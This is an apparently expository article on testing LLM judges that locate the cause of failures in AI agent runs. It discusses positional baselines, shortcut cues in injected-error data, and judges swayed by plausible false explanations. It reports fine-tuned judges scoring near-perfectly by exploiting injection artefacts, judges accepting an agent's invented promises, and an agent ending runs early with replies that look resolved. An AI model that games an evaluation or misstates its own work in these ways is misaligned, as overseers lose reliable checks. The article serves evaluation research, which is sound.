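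With only three experts, this calculation overestimates the highest agreement a judge can reach. If experts in general are evenly divided between two steps, no judge can match more than half of them. But three labels can't split evenly between two steps, so at least two always agree, and the calculation would give an average limit of 75% instead of 50%. Having more annotators label a subset of runs would give a better estimate.

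A simpler reference point comes from treating each expert in turn as the judge and scoring their answers against the other experts' labels. The results from In and colleagues include a random baseline but no human one, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.44 on the long runs is poor or about as good as an expert's. A judge that beats the held-out experts may still not be better at finding causes, because it could be predicting the majority's opinion more consistently than any one expert does.

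## Testing whether a high score comes from reading the run

A judge can agree with carefully made, undisputed labels without diagnosing anything. If the labelled step is the last one in most runs, a judge that always names the last step scores well, but its answers give a developer no information about any particular run. Other shortcuts are harder to notice, especially in runs with injected errors. Testing for shortcuts takes little extra work because the tests reuse labels the team already has.

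### Guessing by position

Naagarajan and Streif scored rules that use only the number of steps in a run. In three sets of customer-service failures by Llama 3.1 agents, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse than the rule on all three.

The rule does so well because most of these agents gave up, and the label marks where they did, usually at the end. In the 88% set, 14 of the 34 runs had only one step. On 38 failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time and random guessing 42.5%. Random guessing scores that high because the runs are short. The range of 67% to 96% covers only three of the 14 sets in the audit, so it shows how misleading a labelling convention can be but doesn't show how good positional rules usually are.

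A judge that loses to a positional rule may still be reading the run. On the longer runs in one set, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for a root cause. Naagarajan and Streif then told another judge, Mistral-24B, that when an agent gives up, the label marks the point where it gave up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. It still trailed the rule on both sets, but much of the original gap came from the judge using a different definition from the labels. A team should check that the prompt and the labels use the same definition before it dismisses a judge.

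### Reporting the gain over the best rule

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best positional rule, in four steps:

1. Score three rules on the labels: always name the first, the middle or the last step. Also calculate the accuracy of random guessing, which is the average of 1/n over runs with n steps.
2. Choose the best of the three using half of the runs, drawn at random, and measure its accuracy on the rest. Repeat this over many random splits and take the average. Picking and scoring on the same runs would flatter the rule.
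3. Subtract that average from the judge's step accuracy. Report the difference with a bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the runs, and a paired permutation test.
4. When testing several judges or sets, correct for the number of tests.

The difference is

L = A_judge − A_position

where A is step accuracy. Here is an invented set of ten runs, with the refund run as run 1:

| Run | Steps | Labelled step | Rule that is right | Judge names | Judge right? |
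|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | None | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Last | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Last | 4 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | Last | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | Middle | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | First | 2 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | Last | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | None | 2 | Yes |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | Last | 3 | No |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | None | 8 | No |

The judge is right in 60% of the runs, compared with 15% for random guessing and 50% for always naming the last step. Its gain over the last-step rule is therefore only 10 points (ignoring step 2, since ten runs are too few to split). Only the judge is right on runs 1, 5 and 8, and only the rule is right on runs 3 and 9, a difference that could easily be luck. With the same proportions, the interval would exclude zero only with about 200 runs or more.

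The gain also depends on which rules the team tries. On the shorter Who&When runs, the best of the three rules scores 14.2% on held-out halves, but always naming the second step scores 26.0%, slightly more than the best judge in the original Who&When paper. Later systems such as RAFFLES, with a reported 51.6%, score well above that. Adding a rule for each fixed step takes almost no extra work, though splitting the runs matters more as the number of rules grows.

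### Hiding most of the run

A judge can beat every positional rule and still rely on a shortcut, such as wording that reveals the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests for such cases: input restriction, cue following, residual accuracy and aggregation.

Input restriction means giving a simple predictor so little of the run that it cannot compare steps, and measuring how often it still finds the label. Xu and Gao tried this on 311 *Who&When Pro* runs in which the agent, ALFAgent, does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error. Their classifier scores each step separately from its counts of words and word pairs, then picks the step with the highest score. It found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8%.

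The comparison was unfair to GPT-4.1, because the classifier had trained on labels from other tasks and GPT-4.1 had not. But it shows that a perfect score on these runs does not require a diagnosis. In one run, the agent says that a book "has been accounted for", although it has searched several drawers without finding one. A person needs the earlier steps to see that this is false. The classifier gives its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Deleting stock phrases like "repetitive loop" left its accuracy at 98.4%, so they do not explain the result. On 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents, the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors from the agent's reasoning alone.

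An injected version of the refund run could have the same problem. If the agent wrote "I already have the policy, so I can now work out the refund" at step 3, a classifier could flag the step without comparing the dates of the two policies. Xu and Gao give two possible explanations for their result. The wording may be a trace of the injection, or the step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it there too.

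In the ALFAgent runs, a judge could also find the injected error without reading any of the text, just by checking which steps have recorded reasoning. The software injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the steps after it have no recorded reasoning. Naming the last step with reasoning is therefore right in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao tried two positional rules, naming the final step and naming the next-to-last step, but these would not have revealed the shortcut because the better one was right in only 2 runs.

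### Moving the cue

A shortcut in the data does not prove that a judge uses it. Cue following tests this by changing the cue while leaving the error where it is. Xu and Gao had a model write a sentence of task-related reasoning for every step after the error, so that the reasoning continued to step 30. They tested zero-shot judges, which have had no training on the labels, and two small Qwen models that they had fine-tuned on the labels, twice each:

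| Judge | Step accuracy on the original runs | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |
| Word-count classifier | 100% | 91.0% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the zero-shot judges lost at most 9. The classifier also lost 9 points, even though it scores each step separately and so can't detect where the reasoning stops. The added text may therefore be slightly distracting in itself, but that effect is far too small to explain the fine-tuned judges' losses.

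A team running this test should measure the change in accuracy as well as the share of answers that follow the cue. Counting only the answers that follow the cue would have missed the problem, because at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30. Most of the correct answers that were lost moved to other late steps.

### Comparing successes run by run

Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the runs that a shortcut gets wrong. In the invented table, always naming the last step fails on five runs and the judge is right on three of them, so its residual accuracy is 60%. This figure leaves out the runs where only the shortcut is right. The full comparison is

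A_judge − A_shortcut = G − L

where G is the share of all runs that only the judge gets right and L is the share that only the shortcut gets right. In the table, G is 30% and L is 20%.

Xu and Gao found a case where residual accuracy alone would have been misleading. In 168 runs by an agent that searches videos, the rule of always naming the last step missed 45 errors, and GPT-4.1 found 27 of them, again 60%. But GPT-4.1 also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so it was 7 points less accurate overall. Residual accuracy also can't be calculated for the ALFAgent runs, because the word-count classifier made no mistakes there and so left no runs to measure it on.

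Two methods with the same score can also differ greatly in which failures they get right. AFTraj is a set of injected and natural failures. Judges read each run turn by turn, and the first turn they blame counts as their answer. GPT-4.1 and a word-count classifier were each right on 82 of the 163 failures, but only 36 of those were failures they both got right.

### Changing the mix and the metric

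Aggregation asks whether a ranking survives a different mix of failures or a different metric. On AFTraj it doesn't. The table adds DeepSeek V4 Pro, a zero-shot judge, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B:

| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 injected failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
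| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Word-count classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |

The probe comes first overall because two thirds of the failures are injected. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 points on injected failures and trails it by 23.6 on natural ones. The two would tie if 63% of the failures were injected (13.9 × 0.63 ≈ 23.6 × 0.37). The actual share is 66%, so a slightly lower share would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead. A team's production failures are all natural, and the zero-shot judges score well above the probe on natural failures.

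Part of that lead may come from the type of task, because every coding failure in AFTraj is injected. The zero-shot judges may also partly be agreeing with similar models, because models helped label the natural failures.

Natural failures also contain shortcuts. Xu and Gao used 468 failures from the web-search and tool-use part of AFTraj to train two classifiers, separately for injected and natural failures. One classifier used the words of a turn, and the other used only its structure, such as who was speaking, how long the turn was and where it came in the run. On injected failures, the word classifier found the labelled turn 64.2% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the structure classifier. On natural failures, the structure classifier did better, at 63.1% compared with 58.1%. A judge trained on natural failures could therefore also score well without understanding them.

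For Aegis, the injected set whose labels name agents instead of steps, the choice of metric decides whether GPT-4.1 looks useful. Several agents can be at fault, and one common metric is micro-F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of blamed agents who are at fault and R (recall) is the share of agents at fault whom the judge blames, both pooled over all runs. Blaming every agent in every run gives a precision of 37.8% and a recall of 70.2%. (Recall is below 100% because some names in the labels don't match the names in the runs.) The resulting F1 is 49.2%, practically the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 names exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of runs, and blaming everyone does so in 1.5%. After Xu and Gao corrected differences in capitalisation and spacing, GPT-4.1's lead on F1 grew to only 4.3 points, so the metric was the main problem. A team should score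 "blame everyone" on any metric that it plans to use.

### Training or tuning on injected errors

Splitting the data by task does not prevent these shortcuts. The fine-tuned ALFAgent judges scored nearly 100% on tasks outside their training data, because the injection software had left the same cue in those runs too. They would have ranked 41 points above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard, but their diagnoses of runs without the cue would have been much worse than an untrained judge's.

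Tuning a prompt on injected runs carries a milder version of the risk of training on them. Examples from these runs can show the judge what an injected step looks like, and picking the prompt that scores highest on them may reward the judge for recognizing such steps. The only convincing final test is therefore a set of natural failures with human labels that the team uses neither for training nor for choosing a prompt.

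It is also worth checking the data before training anything. Zhao and colleagues, who built CatchBench, require injected data to meet five conditions:

- The error corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- No simple check of how the data was built can find the error.
- Injected and clean runs are otherwise similar.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the error is real.

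Zhao and colleagues made two injected sets, and neither has met all five. In one, a check for a broken link between steps found every edit. They publish both sets as diagnostics and draw no conclusions about judges from them, which seems right.

A word-count classifier that scores one step at a time is a good first check. If it finds most of the errors, the team should look at its highest-weighted words and repair the injection process. The agent should record its reasoning after the error just as it did before. The team could also add harmless instructions at other steps, such as telling the agent to explain its next action in different words, so that a judge can't find the error by looking for signs of interference. Injected data that passes such checks can still be useful for training, since it is by far the cheapest source of labelled steps.

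### Where current judges stand

The step-naming part of CatchBench avoids injection by using natural failures with human labels, namely the 126 shorter Who&When runs. Every judge in its main comparison reads the whole run at once and answers once, with long steps cut to 1,500 characters. Zhao and colleagues also score methods that use no language model:

| Method | Names the labelled step | Has it among its top three |
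|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 75.4% |
| Ranker trained on execution features | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Position alone | 15.9% | 51.6% |
| Nova Micro | 12.7% | 39.7% |
| Random guessing | 11.9% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.5 beats the position-only baseline by 29 points (95% interval 18 to 41), so it must be using something in the text. Its lead over always naming the second step, which scores 26.0% on the same runs, is about 19 points. The order of the best judges is less certain, since the intervals for GPT-5.5's lead over the next three all include zero. The 45% to 50% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 comes from repeated runs through one fixed channel, outside the main comparison. Zheng and colleagues similarly found 43% to 52% for five commercial models on a smaller sample of these runs.

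Guessing by position alone is much harder to beat when a method may name three steps. Three steps are a third of a typical run, so the guesses include the labelled step in 51.6% of runs, only 15 percentage points below GPT-5.5.

CatchBench uses natural failures, so a judge can't score well by spotting traces of injected errors, and its references show how much of a score position and chance can explain. The design doesn't rule out every other shortcut, and nobody has yet moved cues around in these runs the way Xu and Gao did with ALFAgent's. The runs and their labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. A team could avoid that problem by using a small private set of its own failures.

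### What prompted judges rely on

The best evidence about how zero-shot judges pick a step comes from further edits to the ALFAgent runs. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning and left its actions and observations, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.1% for GPT-4.1, from 57.2% to 15.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 56.3% to 10.6% for o3. Rewording the reasoning at the error step changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by less than two points, which could be due to chance. The judges therefore depend heavily on the agent's stated reasoning, but apparently not on its exact wording.

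The judges don't seem to look for places where the agent openly admits a problem either. When the reasoning at the error step openly described a repetitive loop, GPT-4.1 found the error in 8 of 53 runs, compared with 175 of the other 257. The rewording kept every claim intact, so the judges may still be reacting to a suspicious claim without checking it against earlier steps.

Wrong answers often name a step after the error, in 68% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 79% for Claude Sonnet 5, but these figures alone don't show a preference for late steps. The ALFAgent errors come early, with an average of 21 of the other 29 steps after them, so wrong answers chosen at random would be late about 72% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible reason why methods that score steps separately might favor late steps, which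 is that later steps inherit the mistake and can look worse than its source.

Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on seven small open models. These simple classifiers read a model's internal activations at the end of each step to recognise the labelled step. On the shorter Who&When runs, a probe on Qwen 7B found that step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the model's own answers under the best of three prompts. Probes beat prompting for all seven models, and the researchers conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do.

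The result shows that the activations contain information that helps predict the label, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it when it answers. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled steps, so the comparison resembles the one between the word-count classifier and GPT-4.1. Activations can also reflect a step's position, and the study reports no positional baseline. Always naming the second step would score 26.0% on these runs, so position could explain a good part of the probes' 36.5% to 47.6%, but probably not all of it.

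Zheng and colleagues also intervened in the models. They used labelled runs to find which attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, focus on the labelled step. They then fed the step that most of these heads favoured into the components that write the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2%, so the model held some useful information that had little influence on its original answers. The method is a promising way to improve small judges, but forcing a signal into the answer can't show what the model relied on before the intervention.

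The most practical finding for a team that uses a prompted judge is that the judge depends on the agent's recorded reasoning. Many agents record none, and a judge that scores well on runs with reasoning may do far worse on runs without it. When the reasoning is available, it is the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong.

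## Testing for bias toward plausible explanations

A judge that relies on the agent's account of a run can produce a diagnosis that reads well and is false. Step accuracy reveals only part of this problem, because it ignores the explanation, and the explanation is what a developer acts on. Judges can go wrong in three ways here, and the refund run illustrates each:

| Fault | Example | What the record shows |
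|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts a false explanation that another model wrote | At step 2 the agent misread the order value as $400, and 10% of $400 is $40 | Step 2 gives the value as $200 |
| The judge writes a false explanation itself | At step 6 the agent doubled the 10% rate because the order was over a week late | The agent never opened the policy that gives 10% |
| The judge names the right step for the wrong reason | At step 3 the search returned only the old policy, so the agent couldn't have known better | The search returned both versions, with dates |

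All three explanations account for the $40, so anyone who doesn't check the record could easily believe them. They would also lead a developer to look for the fault in the wrong place. After reading the last one, a developer might add the current policy to a search index that already contains it, but the judge would still get full marks for step accuracy.

### Accepting another model's explanation

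This fault matters when one model reviews another's diagnoses. The best-controlled evidence comes from questions about images. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer both alone and with explanations that supported it. These explanations were ordinary justifications, the reasoning that had produced the answer, or arguments that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

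| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning behind the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers, and deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than ordinary justifications. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also stopped rejecting many correct answers, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

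Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its readiness to accept:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ [ z(W) + z(C) ]

Here W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, an ordinary justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges therefore became more willing to accept any answer, while their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones barely changed.

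An explanation's content seems to matter more than its presence. Generic text that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Knowing the subject only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, such arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

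The judges in these tests compared a short answer with one picture, whereas a judge diagnosing an agent failure has to search a long record. Results also varied widely between models. The eight open models lost about 20 points and four of the six proprietary ones lost 4 to 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected wrong answers more often when an explanation came with them. Diagnosing judges plausibly have a similar bias, but its size is unknown. It could be larger, because the effect on ratings grew when Cai and colleagues merged the answer and its explanation into one response, which is the form most diagnoses take.

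### Swapping in a false cause

A team can adapt this design to its own failed runs:

1. Choose runs whose cause is settled, preferably by replay.
2. For each run, write a true diagnosis and a false one of similar length. The false one should account for the failure but contradict the record, as the $400 story does.
3. Have a second person confirm that the false diagnosis really is false. Blaming step 6 of the refund run would not qualify, because a careful annotator chose that step.
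4. In separate calls, show the judge the run with the bare claim ("the cause is a misread order value at step 2") and with the full explanation. Ask it to accept or reject.
5. Report the acceptance of true and false diagnoses separately, with and without the explanation.

The test needs a moderately large set of false diagnoses. For example, if explanations change the judge's verdict on a fifth of them and lower the rejection rate by a net 13 percentage points, a team needs about 90 false diagnoses for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

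A second test varies how polished the writing is. The team writes each diagnosis once as terse notes and once as fluent prose, with the same step, cause and cited facts, and checks that neither version adds anything. Any difference in how often the judge accepts them then comes from the writing. The difference may be small, since Cai and colleagues found no correlation across their 41 persuasion techniques between how rhetorical an explanation was and how much it misled the judges. But they did not hold the facts constant across techniques, so the polish test is still worth running, though a judge that passes it may still fail the swap test.

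### Comparing faulty runs with their clean originals

A judge can also appear to detect faults when it is only reacting to features that the run would have had anyway. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrates this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script resolves each case correctly, then a program introduces one fault at a known step and replays the calls. This produced 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, alongside 100 clean runs. Four of the fault types, such as paying a refund without the required eligibility check, don't change a word of the agent's final reply.

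A judge built on Qwen2.5-14B, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these four types. It cannot have detected any of them, because its input was identical to that of the clean run. It simply disliked certain replies, and flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. The measure that exposes this is paired discrimination:

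Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Δ was zero on all four types. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of these faults, but Δ was still zero.

A further experiment varied what the judge saw and what it had to do. The table gives Δ for the faults that leave the reply unchanged:

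| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees only the request and reply** | 0 | About 0 |
| **Sees every step** | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps to find these faults, but the instruction also made a difference. A team comparing two judges should therefore change the prompt and the visible record one at a time.

For a diagnosing judge, the comparison has to cover the named step as well as the verdict:

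1. Inject one fault into each of a set of successful runs, and keep the originals.
2. Give the judge both versions in separate calls with the same prompt. The prompt must not reveal that anything failed, and it must allow the answer "no fault".
3. Count how often the judge reports a fault, and how often it names the injected step, in the faulty runs and in the originals.
4. Subtract the originals' rate from the faulty runs' rate, separately for each type of fault.

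Suppose a judge blames the payment step in 70 of 100 refund runs with a wrong payment, and in 60 of the 100 original runs without that error. Only 10 points of its apparent 70% accuracy are then due to the fault. A judge can also name the right step often even if it can't tell which runs are faulty. In Mohammadi's test, a smaller judge built on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts barely separated faulty runs from clean ones. It still named the injected step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged. Whether the fault led it to those steps depends on how often it blames the same steps in clean runs.

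Clean scripted runs are unusually tidy, so the set should also include successful runs by the real agent. In 60 runs where a model operated the support desk, a rule checker found 13 failures. The judge that saw and checked every step caught 6 of them, and flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. In all 7 failures it missed, the agent stopped too early, with a reply that reads as though it had resolved the case. The judge and the agent were the same model, which may have contributed to the misses, but the judge had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program injected.

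Production prompts often tell the judge that the run failed. A team can test the effect of this by telling the judge that some successful runs failed and counting how often it names a cause. If the judge explains these nonexistent failures as convincingly as real ones, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the acceptance check was right to fail a run.

### When the judge writes the false explanation

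Mohammadi's judge also wrote false explanations. In one type of fault, the agent handles the case correctly but adds an invented promise to its reply, for example that it has cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps of that run, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and reported no fault with 92% confidence. It missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In 11 of those 41 cases, the judge mentioned the false sentence in its explanation and accepted it. The 50 promises used only four different sentences, so the miss rate could be quite different with other wording.

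Root-cause analysis of cloud systems resembles diagnosing agent failures, because in both the model must work back from symptoms to a source. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models. Each model received the alerts set off by a single fault and proposed up to three faulty components, each with a fault type and the path by which the fault had spread. A path counted as valid if its links existed in a map of the system, even if the fault had not taken it.

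On one of the two systems, Llama 3.3 proposed at least one valid path in 61% of cases when it answered in a single pass, and it proposed the right component and type of fault in 29%. When it could plan and explore the system with tools, it proposed a valid path in 78% of cases, but it still got the component and type of fault right in only 29%. Exploration made its explanations more consistent with the system but no more accurate. A judge diagnosing an agent's failure could likewise link real steps of a run into a chain of influence that never occurred.

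GPT-5 then labelled the reasoning errors in 3,073 of these diagnoses. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely when the model had settled on one hypothesis too early, chosen its evidence arbitrarily, or failed to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted. These associations don't establish that the errors caused the wrong answers, since difficult cases may produce both. The three errors are still worth looking for when reading a sample of a judge's diagnoses.

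### The right step for the wrong reason

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, measured this fault directly on agents' runs. Open models read customer-service and coding runs step by step, flagged errors and explained them. Three experienced data scientists then assessed 1,131 of the flagged errors:

| The experts' verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, right reason | 555 | 49% |
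| Right place, wrong or inadequate reason | 289 | 26% |
| No error there | 287 | 25% |

The judges gave poor explanations for about a third (289 of 844) of the errors they located correctly. The paper reports that its strongest judge scored about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. When its counts are pooled over both kinds of run, no judge scores above 87% for location or 60% for reasoning. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, which got both the location and the reasoning right for 35% of the errors it flagged at low reasoning effort and 58% at high effort.

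These judges had the task of flagging every error rather than finding the cause of a failure, and they couldn't see later steps. The experts reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so the figures don't measure missed errors. The experts also read each explanation before assessing it, so if plausible text sways people too, the true share of good explanations is lower than 49%.

To detect this fault, a team has to score the explanation separately from the step. Zhao and colleagues' Fine-MFA records, described earlier, allow this. Their guideline also has questions that distinguish between explanations of the same step. One is whether the agent misread a value or read it correctly but attached it to the wrong object. Another is whether it chose the wrong target or chose the right one but acted on something else. Each answer usually calls for a different repair.

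Checking whether a judge picks the right category of cause is a rougher measure. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain judge given the list of possible categories picked the right one in 18% to 21% of failures. A system that first broke the run down into a structured description did so in 42% to 46%.

### Asking what a correction would change

A true explanation can be useless if it leaves out another cause that is enough to produce the same failure. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model explained the refusal by the assets alone, so a family that followed its advice would reduce its assets, apply again, and be refused because of the home. Similarly, in the refund run described earlier, correcting only the amount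 would still leave the run a failure because the e-mail was misdirected.

In the study, 20 models explained refusals under seven rule systems, which covered computer access and public benefits. A program checked whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges then rated 2,800 explanations, mostly of refusals with several independent causes. The table gives the AUROC of their ratings, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that passed this check above a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing would score 0.5.

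| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would changing these facts get the request allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

On the question about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the two highest ratings. Many of these explanations did contain a true reason, but the ratings barely differed between explanations that cited a true reason and those that did not.

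These were refusals by fixed rules, not failures by agents. The rules determine exactly what would happen after a change, while the result of correcting an agent's step depends on what the agent does next. The 0.97 is therefore probably optimistic for agents, and Qwen's 0.67 shows that a better question doesn't make every judge reliable. When an agent's run has several independent causes of failure, correctly explaining one of them still isn't enough for a developer to know how to make the run succeed.

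To test whether a diagnosing judge favors plausible explanations, a team needs runs with replay results, including some with two independent faults. The team asks the judge, in separate calls, whether an explanation is true of the run and whether the run would have passed if the agent had made the proposed correction and then continued alone. It then compares both sets of answers with the replays. The calls are separate because an earlier question can influence a later answer. For example, GPT-6 Luna's ratings of general quality were more informative when it had first answered the question about outcomes than when it gave only the ratings.

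The question helped judges assess explanations, but a similar request did not help models write them. When Arunkumar V told three models to say exactly what the person should change, their explanations were no more likely to contain a change that worked. But asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of explanations that could reverse the decision by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. The explanations became longer, and in those from most of the small models, a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant. Before naming the decisive step, a diagnosing judge could similarly list every fault that would be enough to make the run fail.

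### Constraint checks and a violation log

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to give the judge facts that a separate process has checked. AGENTRX, the system that Barke and colleagues built, does this in four stages:

1. It converts the run into a standard format.
2. It generates constraints. Some come from the tool descriptions and company policy and apply to every run. Others come from the task and what has happened so far.
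3. It checks each constraint at the steps where it applies. Code checks exact matters such as amounts, and a language model checks the rest. Every violation goes into a log with its step and the evidence.
4. A judge reads the run and the log, with a checklist of questions about each category of error, and names the critical step and category. It may overrule the log.

For the refund run, one constraint could require the agent to open the latest version of a policy when a search returns several. Code can compare the dates and log a violation at step 3. Another could require any refund to equal the policy's rate times the order value, which the agent violates at step 6. But if the system takes its rules from the old policy, it will calculate $40 as the correct refund and log nothing at step 6. The judge would then have apparently solid evidence that the payment was right.

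The results for GPT-5 show that the log can help or hurt. The table gives step accuracy:

| Failed runs | Plain judge | With checklist | With violation log | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 customer-service runs | 32.2% | 32.2% | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| 42 cloud-incident runs | 80.9% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| 44 web and file runs | 31.8% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| The 27 shorter web and file runs | 42.0% | 42.0% | 45.7% | 46.9% |

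The log helped most on the customer-service runs, which come with a written policy and precise tool descriptions. It made the judge worse on the full set of web and file runs but helped a little on the shorter ones, for which AGENTRX generated constraints step by step instead of all at once. Barke and colleagues acknowledge that false or weak violations can mislead the judge. A false entry in the log may be particularly convincing because it looks like the result of a check.

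The highest accuracy on the customer-service runs was 54.0%, from a judge that had the log and chose the step before the category. Asking in that order lowered accuracy on the cloud incidents, so a team should try both orders. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, the announcement of AGENTRX's public release, reports overall gains of 23.6 points for the step and 22.9 for the category. These exceed the largest gains over the plain judge in the paper's tables, which are 21.8 and 20.7 points. Both of those come from the 29 customer-service runs, where a single run changes accuracy by more than 3 points. No experiment tested whether the judge's explanations became more accurate or whether the judge became harder to mislead.

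The main drawback is the extra model calls needed to write and check constraints, which increase with the length of the run if the system works step by step. Constraints that depend only on tools and policy need fewer model calls because a team can reuse them. On their own, they raised step accuracy on customer-service tasks from 32.2% to 41.4%. A person should read these constraints before use, since an error in one affects every diagnosis.

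### Citations, rival causes and predictions

Requiring the judge to cite a step for every factual claim is an easy safeguard if a program checks the citations. A program that looks up step 2 will find $200 and show that the $400 explanation is wrong. Without a check, citations may make matters worse, because a correct pointer to the wrong evidence can apparently persuade a judge. In a further test with 12 judges, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that a proposed answer named. The box marked that object accurately even when the answer was wrong. Adding it to an explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 57.5% to 50.3%.

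Checking citations also won't expose every false explanation. A judge that wrongly claims the agent doubled the rate could correctly cite the late delivery at step 2 and the $40 at step 6, but invent the link between them. The judge should therefore cite evidence for each link too, and mention any evidence against it.

A judge that considers rival causes has less reason to settle on the first plausible one. *DeFA* has a model assess, for each candidate cause, whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether it would have turned the failure into a success. In an example from Who&When, a team of agents had to count the films shared by two rankings and answered five instead of six. One agent had retrieved a table that contained the missing film, but a later agent left that film out of the comparison. Checking the table against the comparison rules out the retrieval as the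 cause.

*DeFA* assesses the candidate causes together. A stricter version would use a separate call to argue for each cause, without seeing the others, and then have a judge compare the arguments in random order and at equal length. For three candidates, this takes four calls instead of one. No study cited here has tested this version on agent failures, but it is worth trying because Riddell and colleagues associate early commitment with damage. The number of candidates should depend on the evidence. When Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses from every model, the models often struggled to find a second and third, even if they were confident in only one.

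A judge reviewing another model's diagnosis can make its own before reading it. Cai and colleagues tested a similar instruction on 10 judges, and it raised the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 13% in relative terms. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised it by 25%. That instruction requires no extra calls, but its effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a loss of 1.0 point for another.

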